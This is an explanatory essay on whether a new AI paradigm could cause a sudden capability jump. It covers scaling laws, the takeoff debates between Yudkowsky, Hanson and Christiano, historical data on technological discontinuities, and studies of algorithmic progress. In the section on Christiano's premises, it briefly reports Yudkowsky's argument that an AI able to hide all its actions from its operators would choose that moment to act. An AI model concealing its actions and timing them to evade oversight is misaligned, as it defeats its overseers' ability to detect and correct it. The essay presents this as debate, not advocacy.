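# Could a new AI paradigm, rather than continued scaling, cause a sudden jump in capability?

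## What counts as a new paradigm, a trend and a jump

A paradigm in artificial intelligence (AI) is a basic way of building systems, including the kind of model, what it learns from, and how developers train and run it. Much of AI's recent progress has come within one paradigm, as companies applied more computation and data to broadly similar methods. Some researchers argue that a better way of learning could suddenly improve AI's abilities, even if every trend until then had been smooth. Others expect new ideas to arrive piece by piece and become part of the existing trend. The dispute matters for safety because a sudden jump could leave governments and developers little time to react and put one company or country far ahead of the rest. It is hard to settle, partly because people use "paradigm" and "jump" to mean different things.

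### The present paradigm

Today's leading models are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple connected units. Adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, set the strength of each connection. Most of these models use a design called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a transformer has an "attention" mechanism, which helps it focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that determine the meaning of a sentence.

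Building such a model starts with pre-training. The network receives text and predicts what comes next, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. This repeats over billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant.

After pre-training, developers train the model further by showing it examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises bad ones. The reward may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from a check that the answer is correct. This stage used to be small compared with pre-training, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that over the past year the later stages have begun to match and overtake general pre-training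 as the largest use of computation. The study, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, examines how AI might go from ordinary human ability (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) to outperforming large groups of experts (superintelligence, or ASI).

After training, the developers fix the model's parameters. What a user tells the model can still affect its answers while the text remains in the context window or in a store that the model can search, but it doesn't change the parameters. The amount of computation used for each answer can also vary. A reasoning model writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it replies, and longer chains often give better results on hard problems. Researchers call the computation used to produce an answer inference-time or test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training.

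Researchers are working on removing the fixed-parameter step. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Downes, 2026) discusses a November 2026 paper by Jiajun Fan and colleagues on a language model that adjusts its own weights. Fan and colleagues damaged a 27-billion-parameter model and had it repair the fault, and they found that self-repair worked better in larger models. Downes thinks their paper may one day count as a major turning point, though repairing deliberate damage is still far from learning a profession on the job.

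### Scaling laws

The trend that a new paradigm would have to beat has a mathematical form. During pre-training, developers track the "loss", a number that measures how badly the model predicts text; lower is better. A scaling law relates the loss to the resources that go in. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic version:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here *C* is the computation (model size or the amount of data can take its place), *L*∞ is a floor below which the loss cannot fall, *A* is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the loss falls toward that floor as *C* increases.

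In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) fitted such curves to transformers of many sizes. For computation divided well between model size and data, they found an exponent of about 0.050. Their curve had no floor, though they noted that it must flatten eventually. With this exponent, ten times the computation cuts the loss by about 11%. A model with a loss of 3.00 would reach 2.67 with ten times the computation and 2.38 with a hundred times. Halving the loss would take about a million times as much. The trend is regular, but each further 11% cut takes ten times as much computation as the one before.

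Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's shape, such as its depth relative to its width, made little difference when its total size stayed the same. This is evidence against large gains from adjusting a transformer's proportions, but it doesn't show what a quite different kind of learner could do.

Scaling laws are fits to data, and researchers have had to correct them. Kaplan's group advised putting most new computation into larger models. With ten times the computation, they recommended a model about 5.4 times as large but only 1.9 times as much text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the development of very large models such as GPT-3 to this advice. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, replaced it with a formula that adds a fixed floor to two terms, one that shrinks as the model grows and one that shrinks as the data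 grow. Their model Chinchilla beat larger models trained on less text. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the corrected formula's forecasts for large runs grew worse as the gap in computation widened between those runs and the smaller ones used to fit it. Whether a result lies above "the trend" therefore depends on which curve is extended, and how far.

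On a graph of capability against training computation, a better method can change the line in two ways, as a newsletter essay from the research group Epoch AI explains. It can shift the line sideways, so that every level of ability takes, say, a third of the computation it did before. Or it can make the line steeper, so that the saving grows with scale. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) reports a measured example of a steeper line, from a technique that enlarges the model during training. Its fitted curves give the technique a 1.6-fold advantage in computation at 10^20 arithmetic operations and a 2.7-fold advantage at 10^25, roughly the budget of a modern pre-training run. A test run at eight times the largest fitted scale matched the curves' prediction, but the 2.7-fold figure is extrapolated to about 8,000 times the scale of that run.

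### Jumps, slopes and leads

People use "discontinuity" to mean at least three things. One is a one-off jump, a sudden rise in capability after which progress may return to its old rate. Another is a change of slope, a lasting change in the rate of progress. Some writers mean that one project pulls far ahead of all others, and that gap need not show up in a graph of the best available AI.

A common unit for measuring jumps is years of past progress. AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, uses it in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The analysis counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes a measure of progress substantially above what the past trend would suggest. The size of the discontinuity is the number of years the same gain would have taken at the past rate. For example, computer chess ratings jumped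 in 2007 by a bit over five years' worth of progress.

Suppose an index of AI ability has risen by 4 points a year for a decade and stands at 100. A laboratory releases a system with a new learning method, and the index immediately rises to 120. This is a jump of five years, because the old trend would have taken five years to add 20 points. If the index then keeps rising by 4 points a year, AI stays five years ahead of the old trend.

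Suppose instead that the new method brings no immediate gain but doubles the yearly rise to 8 points. After three months the index is one point above the old line, too little to distinguish from noise. After five years it is 20 points above, the same gain as from the one-off jump, and the gain keeps growing after that. A change of slope can therefore matter more in the long run but be much harder to notice at first. An insight could also cause both a jump and a steeper slope.

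When a quantity grows by multiplying, ratios are used to convert a jump into years of ordinary progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that "effective compute", which combines better chips, more spending and more efficient algorithms, grows about tenfold a year, though they warn that the true rate could be well above or below that. At that rate, an insight that cut the computation needed for a given result to a tenth (a "compute-equivalent gain" of 10) would equal one year of progress. A five-year jump would require a 100,000-fold cut. An insight has to be larger to stand out from a faster trend. If effective compute grew only 3.2-fold a year, for example, the tenfold cut would equal two years of progress.

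Measuring a jump in years of progress is less exact than it looks, because AI Impacts uses judgement to decide how to extend the past trend, and a different choice can double the answer. If the index in the example had risen by 2 points a year for most of the decade and by 4 only recently, the same 20-point jump would equal ten years of progress at the earlier rate and five at the recent one. AI Impacts also excludes measures that start from zero. For example, the number of scooters of a particular brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which would count as infinitely many years of progress even though the change is uninteresting.

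Large jumps do happen. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that each brought more than a century of progress at the earlier rate all at once, on at least one measure, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The list cannot by itself give the odds of a jump in a particular technology, because it leaves out the many inventions that caused none.

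The choice of measure can matter as much as the choice of trend. Imagine five yearly models that improve steadily at the single steps of a task, and a test that counts only tasks in which all ten steps are right:

| Year | Single steps correct | Ten-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

Both columns describe the same models. The middle column rises by ten points every year. The right column rises by an average of about 3.5 points a year before year 5, then by 24 points in that year, which is nearly seven years of progress at the earlier rate. Plotting the right column as year-on-year ratios would show a slowdown instead, because each year multiplies the score by less than the year before.

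Genewein and colleagues note that analyses of this kind have explained some apparent leaps in language models as products of the scoring. Such leaps can still matter, because if a job needs all ten steps, an employer would care about the right-hand column. Other jumps have a different origin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how models became sharply better at adding large numbers once users prompted them to work step by step. It also notes that a particular skill can appear without warning while overall performance improves steadily.

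Whether capability jumps is also a separate question from whether one developer gains a lasting lead. AI Impacts thinks that one party could arguably gain a decisive advantage only through some large discontinuity. But Epoch AI points out that if a breakthrough is easy to replicate, other laboratories will catch up soon after. A developer could also gain a large lead without a jump, if progress is smooth but very fast. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead means about 19% more capability, but if it doubles every month, the same lead means eight times as much. A project that kept its work secret for three months could then get far ahead of its rivals.

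Continuous progress can still be fast. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* describes how the debate over takeoff, the passage from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, shifted from whether takeoff would be fast or slow to whether it would be continuous or discontinuous. It takes as its reference point the view of Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who expects merely very powerful AI to come before incredibly powerful AI. For example, he expects AI that can bring 50% economic growth to come before AI that can bring 100%, probably by years. Growth on this continuous path would still be faster than any in economic history.

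### Evolutions and shifts

Genewein and colleagues distinguish evolutions of the present AI paradigm from shifts away from it. Evolutions include much longer working memory, training for reliable decisions in interactive settings, and continual learning, in which a model retains what it learns from experience after training has ended. Large research communities already work on all of these with the biggest models. Shifts are more dramatic changes, such as completely new architectures or optimization procedures. Genewein and colleagues give speculative examples, including hardware that imitates spiking neurons, analog computing, and pre-training by reinforcement learning instead of text prediction.

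They expect paradigm shifts mainly when evolution of the present paradigm hits a ceiling, and they call it "near impossible" to predict the shifts or their effects. Forecasts of scaling can extend a past trend, but shifts have no comparable trend, so smooth progress up to now is weak evidence about whether one is coming. Being unable to rule out a shift also doesn't make one likely.

The boundary between a new paradigm and an evolution of the present one is not firm. Genewein and colleagues sort ideas partly by technical novelty and partly by how many people already work on them, and these criteria can conflict. Their description of the present paradigm includes a stage in which the model's parameters are fixed. A model that rewrote its own weights in use would end that stage, yet they class continual learning as an evolution. They also discuss Mamba under evolution, although it is a new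 architecture that offers an alternative to the transformer's attention mechanism.

*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a review of the routes from AGI to ASI, classifies new architectures such as Mamba as paradigm shifts, along with test-time search, the use of extra computation to look for a better answer. Genewein and colleagues instead treat test-time scaling as part of the present paradigm, so by their definition a reasoning model is not a departure from it. Epoch AI, which is interested in efficiency, counts both the move to transformers and the first reasoning models as "software progress" and does not need to distinguish between them.

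Reasoning models are a mixed case under the plain definition of a paradigm. They keep the transformer and the pre-training on text, but they also learn partly from their own attempts at problems and use far more computation when they answer. They count as a break if the old paradigm is defined as "more pre-training", but not if it is defined as "large transformers".

Whether a method counts as a new paradigm doesn't determine how much it raises AI's abilities. Step-by-step prompting changed no weights, yet it sharply improved models' arithmetic. A true paradigm shift might begin well below the best existing systems and take years to overtake them. Genewein and colleagues suspect that people may recognise a new paradigm only once someone has built it at sufficient scale, with heavy investment and perhaps with unsuitable tools. The size of a jump therefore has to be measured against the earlier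 trend. The remaining questions are whether a single insight can cause a jump and whether one already has.

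## 2008 to 2021: the argument that one insight could produce a jump

### A few insights or many small pieces

The modern argument took shape in 2008, in a debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that general intelligence depends on a few deep insights, so a small project that found the missing ones could get far ahead of the rest of the world. Robin Hanson, an economist, argued that a capable mind needs many parts and a lot of knowledge. He expected many organisations to develop these piece by piece and copy or buy them from one another, so no single discovery would put anyone far ahead.

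Hanson also expected the first AIs to be uploaded human brains. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, notes that this looks less likely now that machine learning has advanced much faster than uploading. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) revisited the debate in a long online exchange, where Yudkowsky said that events since 2015 had gone against Hanson even more than Yudkowsky himself had expected. One of his examples was GPT-3, a single language model that could handle a wide range of tasks. GPT-3 is evidence against the idea that each kind of task needs its own machinery. But it was mainly a much larger version of the earlier GPT-2, so it is poor evidence that progress depends on deep insights.

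In 2008, Yudkowsky argued that an insight could raise AI's abilities suddenly, and that an AI able to design better AI would start a feedback loop, with each version building a more capable successor. A jump from an insight and a runaway feedback loop could each happen without the other. The argument that a new paradigm could cause a sudden jump depends only on the claim about insights.

In a 2013 paper, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics", Yudkowsky tried to put the argument in economic terms by asking how much ability a given investment in improving minds returns. His main evidence, which he restated in the 2021 exchange, was human evolution. Natural selection adds genes, and only a few at a time. It shaped our ancestors' brains for tasks such as chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another, yet the same brains could later build nuclear power plants with no new biological design.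 He concluded that at least one small change in a mind's design must bring a huge gain in generality. He estimated that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology humans have, yet they have had nowhere near 10% of humanity's effect on the world.

This is good evidence that such a change is possible, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will find one, or do so suddenly. Yudkowsky allowed that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network's weights, might follow a smoother path than evolution did, because it can learn enormous numbers of shallow patterns from data.

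### Christiano's reply and its premises

Paul Christiano took up the gradualist side in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, against 3% to 4% in recent decades. The essay's case, which Yudkowsky and Christiano went through passage by passage, rests on four premises:

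1. Before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will build a slightly worse one.
2. The slightly worse AI will change the world almost as much.
3. People will see powerful AI coming and invest heavily, and a field with much money in it leaves few large ideas unused.
4. Developers will aim directly at usefulness, which evolution never did, so AI's usefulness should grow more steadily than our ancestors' did.

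Yudkowsky agreed that a worse version of a technology nearly always comes first, but said that it might come only hours earlier. For example, the first nuclear reactor was almost able to sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. Each generation of neutrons in a reactor produces the next, so a small change in the reactor can greatly change its output. If a reactor starts with a million neutrons and each generation is 0.1% smaller than the last, about 45 neutrons remain after 10,000 generations. If each generation is 0.1% larger, there are about 22 billion.

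Christiano replied that feedback in AI would also begin in a weaker form. He argued that if feedback could take some system to superintelligence in a day, then years earlier it could have taken another system there in a month, and that earlier system would have taken off first. He pictured AI doubling the speed of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again three months after that. If such intervals began at a year and kept halving, any number of doublings would fit within two years. The reactor example is also about feedback, so it supports a jump from an insight only if the insight itself carries a system past the threshold.

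The premise that a slightly worse AI would have nearly the same effect is much more doubtful. Yudkowsky pointed out that a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that used all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also argued that an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing from its operators would have reason to wait, while one that could hide everything would have reason to act. A small gain in ability could therefore bring a large change in behaviour.

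Christiano said that he had no strong view about how much technology two successive systems would share. He claimed instead that whatever the first world-changing system did, earlier systems would have been able to do practically the same thing. That answers the Bitcoin example, but it makes the premise harder to support, because the premise is now that abilities themselves grow smoothly, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

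Christiano accepted that a single trick can transform an individual AI project. He thought this rarely happens to the best system in a well-funded field, because the people working on it have already found the easy gains. He would be surprised if research spending produced something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return would not surprise him in a case chosen for its success. He attributed AlphaGo's sudden advance in computer Go to a large laboratory taking over from individual programmers. In 2021 he put annual spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion and expected it to reach trillions before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. He said his view would move closer to Yudkowsky's if total spending instead jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

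Yudkowsky answered that money often goes to the wrong place. Plenty of people were paying for better ways to travel when the Wright brothers built their aeroplane, and armies were spending heavily on weapons when physicists built the first atomic reactor. He argued that AI capability would jump if one group spent $1 billion on the right approach before anyone else had spent $100 million on it, however much the industry was spending on other approaches. On this account, the chance of a jump depends on how much of the money goes to unfashionable ideas, which the field's total spending doesn't show.

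Christiano left a gap in his own case by noting that a new competitor that improves faster can also bring very large gains. The size of the jump then depends on whether people switch while the new method is still slightly worse than the old one or only once it is far better. He was betting that they would switch early. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects a new paradigm, responds to the same objection in *Foom and doom 1*. He concedes that very profitable technologies rarely arrive long after they become possible, but cites wheels on suitcases as an exception.

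Christiano argued that chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers because evolution did not select for engineering ability, whereas AI developers aim at usefulness. If a general ability to learn is valuable, developers will accept higher costs or slower speeds to get it early, so the first systems that have it will be weak. Yudkowsky found this plausible but said that it doesn't rule out a jump. A laboratory with a promising AI can give it a hundred times as many chips, while a human brain can't be made a hundred times larger. A weak first version therefore gives years of warning only if it takes years to scale up.

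He also complained that the essay treated smooth progress as the default and examined each exception only for reasons it might not apply to AI. This is a fair criticism of its method, and the obvious remedy is to find out how often technologies have progressed smoothly.

### How often technologies have jumped

Researchers at AI Impacts gathered suggestions of sudden advances from their own knowledge, online searches and the public, to whom they offered a reward. For each suggestion, they looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the height of the tallest structure or the speed of a message across the Atlantic. They ended up with 38 trends in about 21 areas. They then measured how far each new data point was ahead of the earlier trend, extended as either a straight line or an exponential.

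They called a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. They labelled a jump "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point stood well outside any reasonable continuation of it. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years. Of these, 39 were large, but only 14 were both large and robust. Those 14 came from ten events and appeared in 12 of the 38 trends.

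Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, discussed what might lie behind each of the ten:

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress | Possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Over 1,000 | Start of a rapid series of taller pyramids |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 | A cable replaced ships |
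| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 | A working cable after the first had failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 | A wish to frighten Paris from far away |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 | Aircraft at last had the range |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of span | Over 100 | A very busy crossing and a new theory of design |
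| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Power for their weight | About 7,000 | A new source of energy and a huge project |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 | Rockets at last had the range |
| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest temperature of a superconductor | 140 | A new class of materials |

Most of these cases did not come from a sudden insight. New science was central to nuclear weapons and to the superconductor, which carries current without resistance at a temperature that the accepted theory had seemed to rule out, and arguably to the bridge. But Germany could probably have built something like the Paris Gun earlier if it had wanted one, and the *Great Eastern*, a commercial failure, was built largely because its designer thought it was a good idea.

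The transatlantic flight is closer to what a new AI paradigm might look like. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. Grace calculates that if it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But aircraft took another 16 years to gain the range, and they got faster in the meantime. When they finally crossed, they were about four times as fast as the liners. Speed and range had both improved step by step, and the jump came when aircraft could fly far enough to cross the ocean. Someone tracking aircraft as well as ships could have seen it coming, and Grace makes the same point about rockets before the intercontinental missile.

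### From history to odds

The study gives two base rates for large robust jumps. Across the trends, they came at an average rate of about 0.1% a year, or 1% a decade, but because each jump was so large, they accounted for about 14% of all progress. The 1% is the more natural starting point for estimating whether AI will jump in the next ten years, while the 14% is more relevant to whether AI will reach a particular level, such as human ability, through a jump.

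Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers sought out trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found what looked like big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It assumed that a third of these would survive closer study, leaving 4 in 50, and suggested that even this might be too many. In a related analysis, AI Impacts called the chance of any particular jump "quite low" before considering anything special about AI. It found the arguments that AI is different unconvincing but did not consider the matter settled.

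Even a perfect base rate would be hard to apply to AI, partly because the study measures jumps in years of progress. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold each year. At that rate, an insight that cut computing needs a thousandfold would count as only three years of progress, too small for the study to record, even though it could transform the industry. The study's finding that jumps of a century are rare in slow-moving technologies provides very little evidence about jumps of two or three years in a fast-moving one.

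The size of a jump also depends on the trend it is measured against. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship size was growing linearly or exponentially. But warships of the time seem to have grown hyperbolically, and on that curve the lead is only 11 to 13 years. Anyone who thinks AI progress is accelerating will count fewer jumps than someone who extends a straight line through the same data.

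The study also found that jumps were more common in some kinds of measure than in others, which gives some support to Christiano's view. Trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, while trends in all other measures averaged 0.7. None of the six measures that came close to a product's main purpose had a large jump. This fits the idea that progress is steadier when people are directly trying to achieve it, though six measures is a small sample. Nuclear weapons also fit the pattern. They were thousands of times as powerful for their weight as earlier explosives, but it is unclear whether they delivered more explosive power per dollar.

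Other findings give gradualists less support. The rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductivity rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 superconductor and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace cautions that this was a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, jumps are often followed by faster progress, in addition to the one-off gain.

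The study included only two trends from AI itself, chess ratings and the ImageNet image-recognition contest, and neither had a jump equal to ten or more years of progress. The image-recognition data covered just two years before the advance in question.

### What a smooth curve leaves out

Many forecasts of AI have relied on trends in computing. One of the best known is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. It used comparisons with biology to estimate how much computation an AI with transformative effects might need, then projected when that much would become affordable. According to *Biological Anchors*, an essay about the dispute that followed, the report gave a 10% chance of such AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

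Yudkowsky attacked this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a series of imaginary conversations. The first is with Hans Moravec, a roboticist whose 1988 book projected human-level AI for around 2010. Yudkowsky objects that the computation a task needs depends on the method, and nobody knew whether the first human-level AI would use a method like the brain's. A character who speaks for Open Philanthropy suggests that its forecast could still serve as a rough latest date, because paradigm shifts will reduce the computation AI needs. The character then concedes that human ignorance might instead make early AI need much more computation than biology does, which would make the forecast a poor latest date. Yudkowsky's own character partly agrees and concludes that the estimate provides very little information about how early or late AI will arrive.

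The same reasoning applies to a smooth curve of AI progress. Ocean liners grew steadily faster for about eighty years, but nobody could have worked out how fast an aeroplane could go by studying their speeds. A scaling law for transformers likewise contains no information about a method that nobody has tried.

Christiano answered that one should look at the record of the whole field, which already includes the effects of new methods. When he and Yudkowsky discussed how adding transformers would change graphs of AI performance, Christiano expected no dramatic break, because transformers helped a good deal but not hugely compared with what larger models and other improvements were bringing anyway. He admitted that he had only one graph in mind. Yudkowsky said that the decisive technology might not stand out on existing tasks either. He said it might first do well on some task that few people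 were working on, and improve there much faster as it grew.

Christiano also argued that if a world-changing AI could appear suddenly, then products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky did not expect many such products, because regulation and slow adoption would hold back everything before the final system. Christiano thought a theory that made so few predictions about the years before that system should get little credit for past surprises.

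Christiano's complaint is justified as far as the track record goes. Jumpy progress isn't evidence for a view that is compatible with either smooth or jumpy progress before the decisive moment. But that doesn't justify inferring a smooth future from a smooth past, because a field's record is evidence about new methods only to the extent that it includes some. If researchers spent a decade enlarging the same kind of model, the record is mostly evidence about the effects of enlarging it.

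Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for forecasts on which they would disagree. Christiano predicted that annual revenue from Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would quickly reach somewhat under $10 million and then double each year. Yudkowsky said he might bet on "literally anything else but that", but they did not agree on terms. They made more progress on a forecast about mathematics.

### The Olympiad forecasts

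In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky each gave a probability that an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. Christiano set out the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave an 8% chance of gold in at least one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest of the six problems in any of those contests. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%. Christiano said in a comment, preserved on the prediction market page *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, that he had started below 4% for gold and moved up after looking at real problems and medal thresholds.

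Neither man thought a gold medal was likely, so the result could change anyone's relative trust in them only modestly. An observer who trusted them equally beforehand would favour Yudkowsky two to one (16 to 8) after a gold medal, and would favour Christiano only slightly (92 to 84) without one. Christiano thought even the two-to-one update was questionable, because neither of them had studied the subject carefully.

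In July 2025 OpenAI and Google announced that experimental language models had each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Willison (2025), in *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, quotes the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei, who said that OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours, had no tools or internet, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Wei added that the model had not relied on methods narrowly designed for the task. Christiano confirmed that the market should resolve to "yes", so Yudkowsky had given the better forecast.

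Before the bet was settled, Christiano said that a gold medal would change his forecasts substantially. It would raise his probability of a hard, or sudden, takeoff from 30% to 50%, because it would suggest that the pace of AI depends more on social facts and engineering effort than on gradual scaling. It would also raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%.

He also listed limits on what the bet could test. AI's earlier Olympiad results showed hardly any trend to extend. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and it had little economic value, so a surprise there would be weak evidence about whether well-funded fields leave large ideas unused. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. The forecasts therefore mostly tested their intuitions about one difficult task.

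By the time of the contest, a gold medal was also no longer far above the trend. Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, written before the results, pointed out that Google's specialised system AlphaProof had solved four of the six problems in 2024. Solving five was a modest step up from that. General-purpose language models had improved more, since earlier in 2025 the best of them could solve only two of six problems in a similar American contest. Even so, Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) concluded that the medals showed little about progress. The five problems that the models solved were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth, which both models missed, was much harder than anything AI had solved at the time. With slightly different problems, the same models could have missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet.

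## 2012 to 2023: how much progress came from a few large ideas

Yudkowsky expected progress to come from a few deep insights, and Hanson from many small pieces. The history of language models offers a fairly direct test, because researchers have measured them on the same collections of text for more than a decade. But methods and computers improved together, so we have to separate their effects.

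### A steady halving

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, attempted this with published results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. All of the models had been tested on text from Wikipedia or on a standard collection called the Penn Treebank. Ho and colleagues started from the corrected scaling law for model size and data, left out its floor, and added a term for the passing of time:

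$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}\,e^{-a(Y-Y_0)} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\,e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

*N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training text, and *Y* is the year of publication, counted from a reference year *Y*₀. The constants *a* and *b* set how fast better methods shrink each part of the loss when the model and the data stay the same size.

The best fit implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). Methods therefore became about 2.7 times as efficient each year (range: 1.8 to 6.3). Extended over 2014 to 2023, the results suggest a total gain of about 22,000-fold. The computation developers used grew about a millionfold in the same period, so larger training runs contributed more than better methods did.

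Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, introduced in 2017, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That equals nearly two years of progress in methods, or about a fifth of the nine-year total. They also tested whether progress sped up after various dates. The difference was large for the start of 2017 but slight for the other dates, and they found no strong evidence of a drastic change. On these figures, the biggest idea of the period was one contribution among many, as Hanson would have expected.

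But Ho and colleagues warned that they had not seen even a 10,000-fold gain between any two models in their data, and that some ideas might help much more at large scale than at small scale. Versions of their formula in which methods made the scaling curves steeper over time fitted almost as well as the one they chose. So they couldn't tell from their data whether progress came from a steady supply of new ideas or from a few old ones that became more valuable as models grew.

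### Removing one improvement at a time

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They replaced one component of a modern transformer with its older equivalent, trained the model again, and measured how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. This is called an ablation. The components included the methods for marking word order and for keeping the network's internal signals at a steady size, as well as the optimiser, which adjusts the weights.

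No single change brought as much as a fourfold improvement, and most brought far less. The gains also overlapped. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), an analysis by Forethought, which researches the effects of advanced AI, points out that multiplying the separate gains would suggest a 3.5-fold improvement from the early transformer to the modern one, but the measured improvement was only 1.3-fold.

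Gundlach and colleagues also compared transformers with long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), the leading design for language before 2017. An LSTM reads text one piece at a time and carries forward a memory of what it has read. At the smallest scale they measured, the LSTM needed only 6.3 times as much computation as the modern transformer. Based on published work, they found that other innovations added less than another tenfold. So at small scale they could account for a gain of less than 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

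They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, with the transformers running from 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. To reach a loss of 5.3, the LSTM needed about 6 times as much computation as the transformer. To reach a loss of 4.4, it needed 26 times as much. After subtracting a floor of 1.9, they found that the LSTM's loss fell with computation *C* as *C*^−0.067, and the transformer's as *C*^−0.093. Setting the two curves equal shows how the advantage grows:

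$$\text{transformer's advantage} \propto C^{\,1-0.067/0.093} \approx C^{\,0.28}$$

The transformer's advantage over the LSTM nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's computation. On the fitted curves, a transformer needs about 1/7 of the computation to match an LSTM trained with 10^16 operations, and about 1/650 to match one trained with 10^23. The curves for early and modern transformers are almost parallel, so the later refinements reduced the computation needed by about the same factor at every scale.

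The other change whose value depended on scale was Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 correction to the balance between model size and data. Gundlach and colleagues calculated its effect from the scaling formulas instead of training new models. The old and new advice gave similar results at the scales Kaplan's group had tested. The gap grew with the size of the training run but stayed small until runs became very large, which helps explain why the mistake lasted two years.

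In the 2025 version of their paper, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for 6,930-fold of the 22,000-fold gain, with a factor of 2,700 from scale-dependent changes and only 2.6 from everything else. Their revision of November 2026 lowers the explained gain to 3,360-fold, which leaves a factor of about 6.5 unexplained. Better data, better ways of dividing text into units, or many small innovations might explain the rest. The true gap may be wider, because they treat 22,000-fold as the gain from 2012 to 2023, while Ho and colleagues gave it for 2014 to 2023. At the 2.8-fold a year that Gundlach and colleagues quote, the gain over eleven years would be more than 90,000-fold.

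### One switch, years of measured progress

Steven Byrnes gives an example of why this matters in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Suppose transformers are *N* times as efficient as LSTMs at 2018 scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025 scale. Suppose also that everyone switches to transformers in 2018 and then changes only the size of the training runs.

If *N* is 20, a transformer in 2018 matches an LSTM that uses 20 times the computation, and a transformer in 2025 matches one that uses 200 times. No algorithm improves between those years in this example. Developers only get more benefit from having already switched to transformers. But a researcher who measures efficiency against the old LSTM will record a tenfold improvement in methods over seven years, or about 39% a year.

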